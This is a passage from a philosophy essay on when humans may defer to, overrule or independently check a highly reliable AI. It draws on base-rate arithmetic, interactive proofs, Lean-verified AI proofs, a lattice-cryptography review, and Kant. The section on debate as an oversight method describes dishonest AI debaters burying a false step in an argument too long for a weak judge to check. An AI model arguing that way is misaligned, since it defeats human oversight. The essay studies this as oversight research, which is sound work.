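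Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) argues, against Hauswald, that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them responsible for what they say. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, or that people have a duty to rely on them.

These may be good reasons not to call a machine an expert, but they don't make its record a worse reason to believe it. The label matters more to Grundmann's argument, which assumes that the expert has considered the layperson's evidence. This is usually a fair guess about a human expert. People can often check whether a machine received the evidence, because a complete list of its inputs would show which readings it had, even if nobody understood how it used them. The engineer could then see which of her reasons rested on evidence the machine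 hadn't received.

Lange believes that preemption is more dangerous with machines than with human experts. People who are impressed by a machine's record may assume that its output already takes account of whatever they know, when it doesn't. Human experts also hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their field, which gives others a chance to notice that something has gone wrong, but machines often fail without any such sign. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a machine's unexplained diagnosis has nothing to fall back on if the diagnosis is wrong.

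He therefore proposes a total evidence view for machines. People should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the range on which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability*: there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
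- *Conflicting authority*: a human or artificial authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the reservoir case, the first ground would apply if the machine's record came from concrete dams and this dam was an earth bank. The faulty gauge would be novel evidence. But the engineer's opinion alone falls under none of the four grounds, because she isn't comparably reliable and the machine may have considered everything she has. Lange's view is closer to Grundmann's than the names of the two views suggest, because on both, she should defer unless she has something the machine lacks.

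Lange adds a practical reason for keeping people involved. Engineers who always defer may gradually lose their skill and then not notice when one of the four grounds applies. Lackey makes a similar point about people who lose faith in an authority after years of relying on it and find they never gathered any evidence of their own.

The engineer can use the list to decide when to reopen the question, but not how to answer it. New evidence can be weak. If she has noticed a damp patch that the machine's cameras missed, she needs to know whether it is enough to overturn the verdict, given that the machine is right 99% of the time.

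### How strong a reason has to be

Suppose the engineer can run a test on the machine's verdicts that catches half of the machine's mistakes but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct verdicts. Out of 10,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong, and the test flags 50 of them, along with about 10 of the 9,900 correct ones. So about 50 of the 60 flagged verdicts, or 83%, are wrong. The engineer is still right about dams in general only 80% of the time, but when the test flags a verdict, she has good reason to think the machine is wrong.

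If the test wrongly flagged 5% of correct verdicts, it would raise 495 false alarms while catching the same 50 mistakes. Only 9% of the flagged verdicts would be wrong, even though most people would probably call a test with a 5% false-alarm rate fairly good.

The more reliable a machine is, the harder its errors are to identify. Suppose it errs only once in 10,000 verdicts and the engineer has the test with the 0.1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million verdicts, 100 are wrong, and the test flags 50 of them along with about 1,000 correct ones. A flagged verdict is now wrong only about 5% of the time, although the test has not changed.

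The general rule is easy to derive. Let *e* be the share of the machine's verdicts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong verdicts that the test flags, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that it flags. Out of all verdicts, the test rightly flags *d* × *e* and wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *e*). A flagged verdict is more likely wrong than right when the first number is larger than the second, which means that

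*d* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The left side measures how much more often the test flags wrong verdicts than correct ones. The right side is the odds, before anyone runs the test, that the machine is right.

| How often the machine errs | Test | *d* ÷ *f* | Needed to make a mistake more likely than not | Chance that a flagged verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The engineer's own opinion | 4 | 99 | 3.9% |
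| 1 in 100 | Catches half, 5% false alarms | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | Catches half, 0.1% false alarms | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Catches half, 0.1% false alarms | 500 | 9,999 | 5% |

The first row treats the engineer's opinion as a test that flags a verdict whenever she disagrees with it. She is right 80% of the time, so she flags 80% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the correct ones. Such a test can meet the condition only if she is more reliable than the machine. Step 3 puts every critic in this position. But a test that is poor at judging dams, and gives no result for most of them, can still meet the condition as long as it almost never flags a correct verdict.

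Even a test that caught every mistake would need a false-alarm rate no higher than roughly the machine's own error rate. For a machine that errs once in 10,000 verdicts, that is a very demanding standard, although some ways of checking an answer, such as going through a proof line by line, may meet it. Showing that a test meets it is also hard. To be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000, the engineers would have to try their test on about 30,000 verdicts known to be correct and get no false alarms.

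Weak tests can add up. If two tests each flag wrong verdicts ten times as often as correct ones, and they raise false alarms and miss mistakes independently, then both will flag a wrong verdict 100 times as often as a correct one. When both flag the same verdict of the first machine, it is very slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The engineer loses this combined evidence if she discards every reason that can't beat the machine by itself, which supports the total evidence view. But reasons are often less independent than they look. If three engineers learned the same rule of thumb from the same textbook, their agreement should count more like one test than three.

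*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) gives a version of the rule that takes into account how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the machine says that a dam is safe, and that keeping an unsafe dam in service is 20 times as bad as closing a sound one. The engineer should then multiply the right side of the condition by 1/20, so a ratio of about 5 justifies closing the dam. The test with 5% false alarms meets this threshold, even though the machine is still probably right. If the machine says that the dam is unsafe and she wants to keep it in service, she should multiply by 20 instead, and she needs a ratio of 1,980. Acting on an objection is therefore much easier to justify when the machine may have missed a danger than when it may have raised a false alarm.

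### What happens when people overrule better predictors

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of justifiably overriding a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs, his leg is definitely broken, and people who have just broken a leg very rarely go to the cinema.

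Meehl thought that psychologists seldom had evidence this good about their patients, and later research supports him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were clearly better in at most 16%.

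These studies compared experts with formulas, but generally didn't look at what happens when an expert sees a formula's answer and rejects it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and could override it. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random.

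The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked and to have reacted less strongly to striking events, roughly as Meehl's example would suggest. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular judge does. But a judge who believes she is in the top tenth has little reason to ignore the average unless a record of her own past overrides supports that belief.

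Sometimes the machine's judgement is no better than the human's. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed an experiment that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have made them worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim, so a doctor who overrides such a system may not be overriding a better predictor.

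The broadest older survey is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the systems in it are now very out of date. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding people tended to lower the AI's performance where the AI was better, but adding AI tended to raise people's performance where they were better. One explanation is that the more accurate partner was also better at deciding when to trust the other.

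In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky looked for the cause by asking people online to judge, with an AI system's help, whether statements were true. The participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. But when the AI was confident, they also put less effort into finding out for themselves. The same people could therefore show both the engineer's fault and the official's to a small degree. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to leave the uncertain cases to people who could see its prediction.

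None of these experiments involved a machine that was right 99% of the time on questions where people scored 80%. With a gap that large, careless overrides would do more damage, and a careful person would have fewer mistakes to catch. The evidence gives the engineer a strong reason not to overrule the machine on a hunch. But it covers only cases where people replace a system's judgement with their own, and an objection can have other uses.

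### Keeping a belief and checking it anyway

Agolli's paper is about AI agents that review their own work. An agent concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but finds no specific error. One part of the agent accepts the warning and judges that the conclusion is unjustified. Agolli argues that giving up the conclusion at this point can make the agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad, although many people would say the agent should give it up.

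He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning, 900 of them based on faulty reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent has an internal signal, something like a sense of confidence, which is present in 95 of the sound cases and only 45 of the faulty ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 140, of which 95 are sound.

The part that reviews these conclusions can't detect the signal and uses a different clue. It judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Of the 140 conclusions that the agent has kept, it approves 39 and rejects 101. But 57 of those 101 are sound, so an agent that had to drop everything its reviewer rejected would lose more good conclusions than bad ones. A critic can therefore be right in 92% of cases and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule someone.

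The reviewer's rejections are still useful. Only one of the 39 conclusions it approved is faulty, compared with 44 of the 101 it rejected. Suppose that a sound report earns one point, a faulty report loses one, and a check that always finds the truth deducts a fifth of a point. If the agent reports all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked, it scores 57 − 44 = 13. If it checks them first and reports only the sound ones, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lose more points than it saved. So the agent does best if it goes on believing the rejected conclusions but checks them before reporting them.

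The figures are invented, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown a current AI system to work in exactly this way. But the argument depends only on believing a conclusion and relying on it unchecked being separate decisions, which holds for both people and machines.

The engineer's objection can be useful in the same way, though it is much weaker than the reviewer's. Suppose the machine rates a dam as safe and she disagrees. She should accept that the machine is probably right, since it is right in 96.1% of their disagreements. But suppose also that drilling into the dam would settle the matter for €100,000, and that leaving an unsafe dam in service costs €5 million on average. If the earlier error rates hold for dams that the machine rates as safe, a 3.9% chance of losing €5 million is an expected loss of about €194,000, so the authority should drill. When she agrees with the machine,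 the expected loss is only about €13,000, so drilling would not be worth the cost.

Someone who ignored the engineer's opinion would put the chance of error at 1% and the risk at €50,000 for every dam, and would never drill. Grundmann considers whether patients might need a second opinion when the stakes are high, but says this would apply equally to every prescription, not especially to those that sound absurd. That would be right if a layperson's disagreement were unrelated to the expert's mistakes, but in this example the two are related. The officials could find out whether they are related in real life by checking whether the machine erred more often in past cases where engineers objected. A defender of preemption might even accept this, because the officials would be using the fact that an engineer disagreed, without weighing her reasons.

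The engineer's objection could also justify a delay. If the machine recommends demolishing a dam that she thinks is sound, the authority might lower the water to a safe level, which it can reverse, and take a month to examine the foundations before doing anything it can't undo. During that month, everyone involved, including the engineer, could reasonably believe that the machine was right.

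## Checking an answer without understanding how it was reached

An engineer with only her own opinion to go on should usually defer to the reservoir machine, but a test that almost never raises a false alarm can justify overruling it. Humans have such tests for some questions, and a child could do a few of them.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the two factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Checking them takes less than an hour with pencil and paper, and catching a mistake may take only a second. If a machine gave the second factor as 761,838,257,289, its answer would have to be wrong, because the product would end in 9 (1 × 9 = 9) and Cole's number ends in 7.

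A child who noticed this would have a conclusive reason to reject the machine's answer, even though she has never seen its reasoning and is very bad at finding factors herself. Step 3 of the argument allows criticism based only on a fault in the reasoning or on the critic's own skill at the task, so it omits independent checks of the result.

A defender could count the child's multiplication as a judgement at least as reliable as the machine's, so that step 3 already covers it. Step 4 would then be false, because it is the claim that humans have no such judgement.

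Some answers are much harder to check than others. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue without making any such triple all one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A person can check the first claim by working through a list of 7,824 colours. The second claim rules out every possible colouring, and its proof fills almost 200 terabytes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that a program verified this proof and that no one has read it.

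Similarly, if the machine reports a cavity 12 metres below a dam's crest, engineers can check by drilling there, but a single hole cannot confirm a report that the dam has no cavities.

### How a weak questioner can test a strong prover

Asking questions can sometimes replace a long proof. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green owns two socks that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. The man puts the socks behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. The friend will always know if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't.

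Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a mathematical version of this kind of check in the 1980s. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A machine can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names. To prove directly that they are not, it would have to rule out every possible renaming, and two graphs with 50 points each have about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

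Instead, the engineer can test the claim that the graphs differ like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the machine the result.
3. The machine says which graph she started from.
4. They do this 20 times, and she rejects the claim if the machine gets any answer wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough machine will always give the right answer. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely clever machine has a 50% chance of being right in each round. The probability that it answers all 20 rounds correctly is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

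The test never rejects a true claim from a machine that can tell the graphs apart, so it avoids the false alarms that make the errors of very reliable machines so hard to identify. But the engineer learns nothing from it about how the machine distinguishes the graphs. The man with the socks can confirm a difference he can't see, so a critic who lacks the machine's concepts may still be able to check what it does with them. However, he learns only that the socks differ in some way, and his friend could be telling them apart by smell.

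These tests are examples of *interactive proofs*. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, determined exactly which problems such proofs can settle. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, says that two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. IP contains the problems on which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a questioner who works quickly and tosses coins, while a false claim has only a tiny chance of being accepted. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Quickly" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

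One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Someone who plays Hex badly could therefore become almost certain that a winning strategy exists without seeing it.

The method turns the claim into one about a very large sum, then removes one variable at a time. To see how this exposes a false claim, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + *xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. Suppose the prover claims they add up to 6.

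The questioner asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of *y* for any *x*. The correct formula is 3*x* + 1, which is 1 when *x* is 0 and 4 when *x* is 1, so the overall total is 5. To defend a total of 6, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 4*x* + 1. The questioner picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The false formula gives 29, but she works out *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) herself and gets 7 + 15 = 22.

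She would have missed the lie only if she had picked a number for which the two formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she chooses from a million numbers, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most one in a million. With 40 variables, the sum would have more than a trillion terms, but she would need only 40 such rounds and one calculation of her own at the end. The prover's chance would then be at most 40 in a million.

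The theorem assumes that the question has an exact definition, the questioner calculates correctly, and the prover cannot predict her random choices. The prover also needs enough computing power to answer her questions, which can take much more than getting the original answer right. A machine that recognised winning positions in Hex by something like intuition might therefore be right every time and still fail the test. "Safe" has no exact definition for a dam, so the engineer cannot question the reservoir machine this way about its main verdict.

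### Simon says

Philosophers argued about whether a computer's output could count as proof long before anyone could question a machine. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain that Appel and Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer over a month to check. Nobody could go through all the steps by hand.

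The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he starts announcing results, saying that the proof is too long to write out but that he has verified it. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but Simon's prestige is so great that they accept all his results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised step in a proof.

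Tymoczko thought that justifying a step "by computer" had the same form as the "Simon says" of his imagined Martians, since mathematicians accept the step on authority in both cases. He agreed that the four-colour theorem was true and that people had better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon. But those reasons concerned the reliability of equipment, which pure thought cannot establish. He concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem in the way that physicists know the result of an experiment.

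Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, disagreed in 1998. Someone halfway through a long proof may remember proving a lemma earlier and carry on, without first testing her memory and inferring that the lemma is probably true. In Burge's view, she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and her belief is justified by the proof she remembers, not by a fact about her brain. He thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done, only faster, and they knew what it was doing at every stage.

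Burge treated an incomprehensible genius like Simon differently. If people can't follow the genius's reasoning, they can rely at most on a good track record. Duede and Davey extend this to neural networks. They imagine a network that has learned to recognise which graphs need only four colours, and has never been wrong. If it approved all of Appel and Haken's cases, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but nobody would know what procedure the network had followed, so it would not have done the mathematicians' reasoning for them. They add that people can overcome this by making the network write out a proof and checking it with a program they understand, even if the network is completely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read.

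The difference between relying on a source's record and checking its answer matters more to a critic than whether the result is then like pure reasoning or like an experiment. The Martians can count how often Simon has been right, but they can't tell from his record whether today's theorem is one of his rare mistakes, and if they distrust him they can only ask him again. A checking program examines the proof itself, and anyone who distrusts the program can run it on another computer or write a new one.

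### What a Lean check guarantees

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code, with no version for human readers. Alpöge said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Reading that many at 20 pages a day would take over eight years.

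The code was in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A fairly small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog, Xena, eight days before the release, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists all four:

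- *Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?* The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people built it on their own computers without errors.
- *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
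- *Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?* Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one of the independent checkers took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

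Claude's position looks rather like Simon's, since it produced a proof too long for anyone to follow. But the mathematicians who certified the result did not have to rely on Claude's record or Anthropic's honesty, because a checker on someone else's computer could have rejected the code if it had contained an invalid step.

A readable proof by a human author would still have needed checking. Torres writes that on the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the proof. Even a proof's author may want a machine to check it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it without fully understanding it.

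The first of Buzzard's questions is the one a checker can't answer. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little damage because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If somebody accidentally added a condition that no numbers meet, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and a very short proof of it would pass every check.

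In that example, a reader who knows Lean has to check two lines, but other statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand what it proves take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the proof was the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because it would be very hard to prove that a list with a mistake in it was complete.

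Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, and Xena discusses 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

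The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that certain equations for the flow of fluids can break down, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. The Lean proof establishes the theorem on its own, but people who study the written argument to learn why the theorem is true may be studying something that no program has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, so someone will always have to judge some translations between written and formal proofs.

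The software that checks a proof can itself be wrong. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) point out that anyone who trusts a Lean proof is also trusting the kernel, which checks the proof, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the operating system underneath. Both are computer scientists who have argued since 1979 that proofs depend on human discussion. They cite a run of bugs that came to light in the summer of 2026, when Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda missed the error too.

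This is a good reason not to treat one program's approval as final, and it shows that checkers by different authors can miss the same error. But two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on a plain record of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. People still have to trust something, but an error would now have to get past many different programs on many different computers.

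DeMillo and Lipton also complain that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hoped to learn from the proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, make a related distinction between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. Many mathematicians object more broadly to pursuing solutions for their own sake. But one bit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to reject a claim.

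An unreadable proof can also become more readable. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed all of his checks. He has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, though it still depends on thirteen assumptions it does not prove.

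### The cryptographers and the lattice attack

Later that month, a panel of cryptographers had to judge what an AI-written result meant for the security of real systems. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared a set of machine-checked results about lattices with several experts. The most striking was a new quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems of the type the standards use.

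The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* on 30 November 2026. It did not dispute the algorithm, but found that using it against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best attacks people already knew, which were themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the algorithm to break the smallest versions of those standards.

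An attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice, because the theory concerns how fast the number of steps grows as the system gets larger. In an invented example, an old attack on a system of size *n* needs 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and a new one needs 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴, so the new one is far slower. When *n* is 8,192, they take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and 2²⁷⁰⁴ steps, and the new one is far faster. The real standards keep the corresponding size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so they never reach the sizes at which such an attack would be faster.

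The panel accepted a machine's result but rejected a conclusion that an anxious reader might have drawn from it. To do this, the experts had to know how the standards work and estimate how much computing the attack would need, but they did not have to be better than Claude at finding algorithms. They used AI models to help with the estimate and to optimise the attack. They also expected others to improve the attack, so their reassurance applied only to the present.

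Another part of the assessment was harder to check. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on systems whose lattices lack special structure. CIRG counted this, along with supporting theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. But the value of a failed search as evidence depends on how thorough the search was and how often the model finds attacks that exist.

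CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. It also recommended combining systems that rest on different mathematical foundations, and designing software so that people can replace a broken system quickly. These precautions limit the harm from misjudging a claim that nobody can fully check.

### Debate before a weaker judge

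One proposal for answers that can't be formally checked is to have a second machine look for mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The judge would not need to understand the whole subject, because each debater would have an incentive to point out the weakest part of the other's case.

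A dispute about Hex shows why this could work. One debater says that the first player can force a win, and the other denies it. The first names a move, the second names the best reply, and they continue until the game ends. The judge only has to look at the final board, because whichever debater is right has a winning answer to every move the other makes. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides debate perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class of questions that an interactive proof with a single prover can settle.

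"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two debaters, one of them honest, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge got 88.9% right.

Real arguments are less tidy than Hex. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described dishonest arguments so long and complicated that neither debater can find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. A judge who examines a few steps will probably find nothing wrong.

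In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, rather than having to find a false one. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

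The main condition is that the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts make little difference to the whole. Many arguments are unstable. If a conclusion depends on all of 10,000 independent steps, and each is 99.99% likely to be true, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. A formal proof also fails if any step is wrong, but Lean can check every step. A long argument about the geology under a dam could be just as fragile, and nothing could check it in the same way.

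Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could at least rely on those. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

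The models in both studies are now very out of date, and none of the debaters was far better than every human at the subject debated. The results still suggest that debate works best when it leads to something the judge can verify. Otherwise, the judge may just be choosing the more convincing speaker.

### Judging research proposals

The value of an unfinished research project, for example, has no such anchor. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called TASTE, in which AI models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers produced the answer key by scoring the proposals, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose labels the researchers were strongly confident in. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the key 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on about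 55 pairs, or 60%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

A much higher score would be hard to interpret. If a machine were better than the researchers at recognising good research, it would sometimes disagree with them because they were wrong, and the test would count those answers as mistakes. A machine that scored 95% would be very good at predicting what researchers prefer, but their preferences might include shared errors. TASTE could therefore show that a machine had learned to judge like an expert, but not that it judged better than one. Testing that would mean carrying out both projects in many pairs and comparing the results, which could take years, and people might still disagree about which project had been more valuable.

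AI systems have done better on research problems whose results people can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten on public tests. Anyone who doubts a result like this can rerun the tests without knowing how the agents found the method. They would still have to decide whether a model that does well on a test for deception is less likely to deceive people.

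## Whether criticising a machine's purposes means abandoning reason

A test can show that a machine has achieved its goal, but people also have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. Suppose the townspeople below the reservoir accept the machine's estimate that the dam has a 2% chance of failing in the next ten years, and don't claim they could make a better one. They still object to closing the dam because they would rather live with that risk than with ten years of water rationing.

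A defender of the six-step argument could accuse them of irrationalism, arguing that because the machine reasons better than they do, they can reject its recommendation of closure only by relying on something other than reason. They would then be no better than the man who trusts the dam because his family has always lived below it.

### Kant on the laws of reason

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant called his time the age of criticism and wrote that "to criticism everything must submit". He added that religion might claim an exemption for its holiness and the law for its majesty, but that both would then arouse suspicion and lose their claim to sincere respect.

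Reasoning better than its critics may not exempt a machine from criticism. Kant's own criticism didn't depend on knowing more than his opponents. Philosophers had offered proofs that the universe had a beginning and proofs that it did not. Kant thought both sets of proofs were equally good and concluded that neither side knew, which he could show without knowing the answer himself.

Later in the book, Kant wrote that reason has "no dictatorial authority" and that its claims depend on the agreement of free citizens, each of whom must be free to object. *Kant's Account of Reason*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets this to mean that a judgement is reasonable only if it rests on principles that everyone could accept. This is more plausible than reading it as giving everyone a veto, since one person could then overturn arithmetic by refusing to agree.

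The clearest statement of this test is in a footnote to Kant's 1786 essay *What Does it Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?* The essay responds to a dispute between Moses Mendelssohn, who used common sense to guide his metaphysics, and Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, who preferred faith. Kant warned that people who refuse to follow the laws that reason gives itself will end up under laws that someone else gives them. In his account, a genius at first enjoys thinking without rules. Others copy him, each following a private inspiration, until they can no longer understand one another. To restore order, they submit to traditions and documents that nobody may question.

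According to the footnote, people should ask whether they could turn their grounds for believing something into a general principle for using reason. The man in the valley fails this test. If everyone believed whatever they felt sure of about their own home, a neighbour who felt sure that the dam would burst would be equally entitled to his belief, and the two would have no way to settle their disagreement. The official who signs without asking about the machine's record also fails, because if everyone did that, nobody would notice when the machine broke down.

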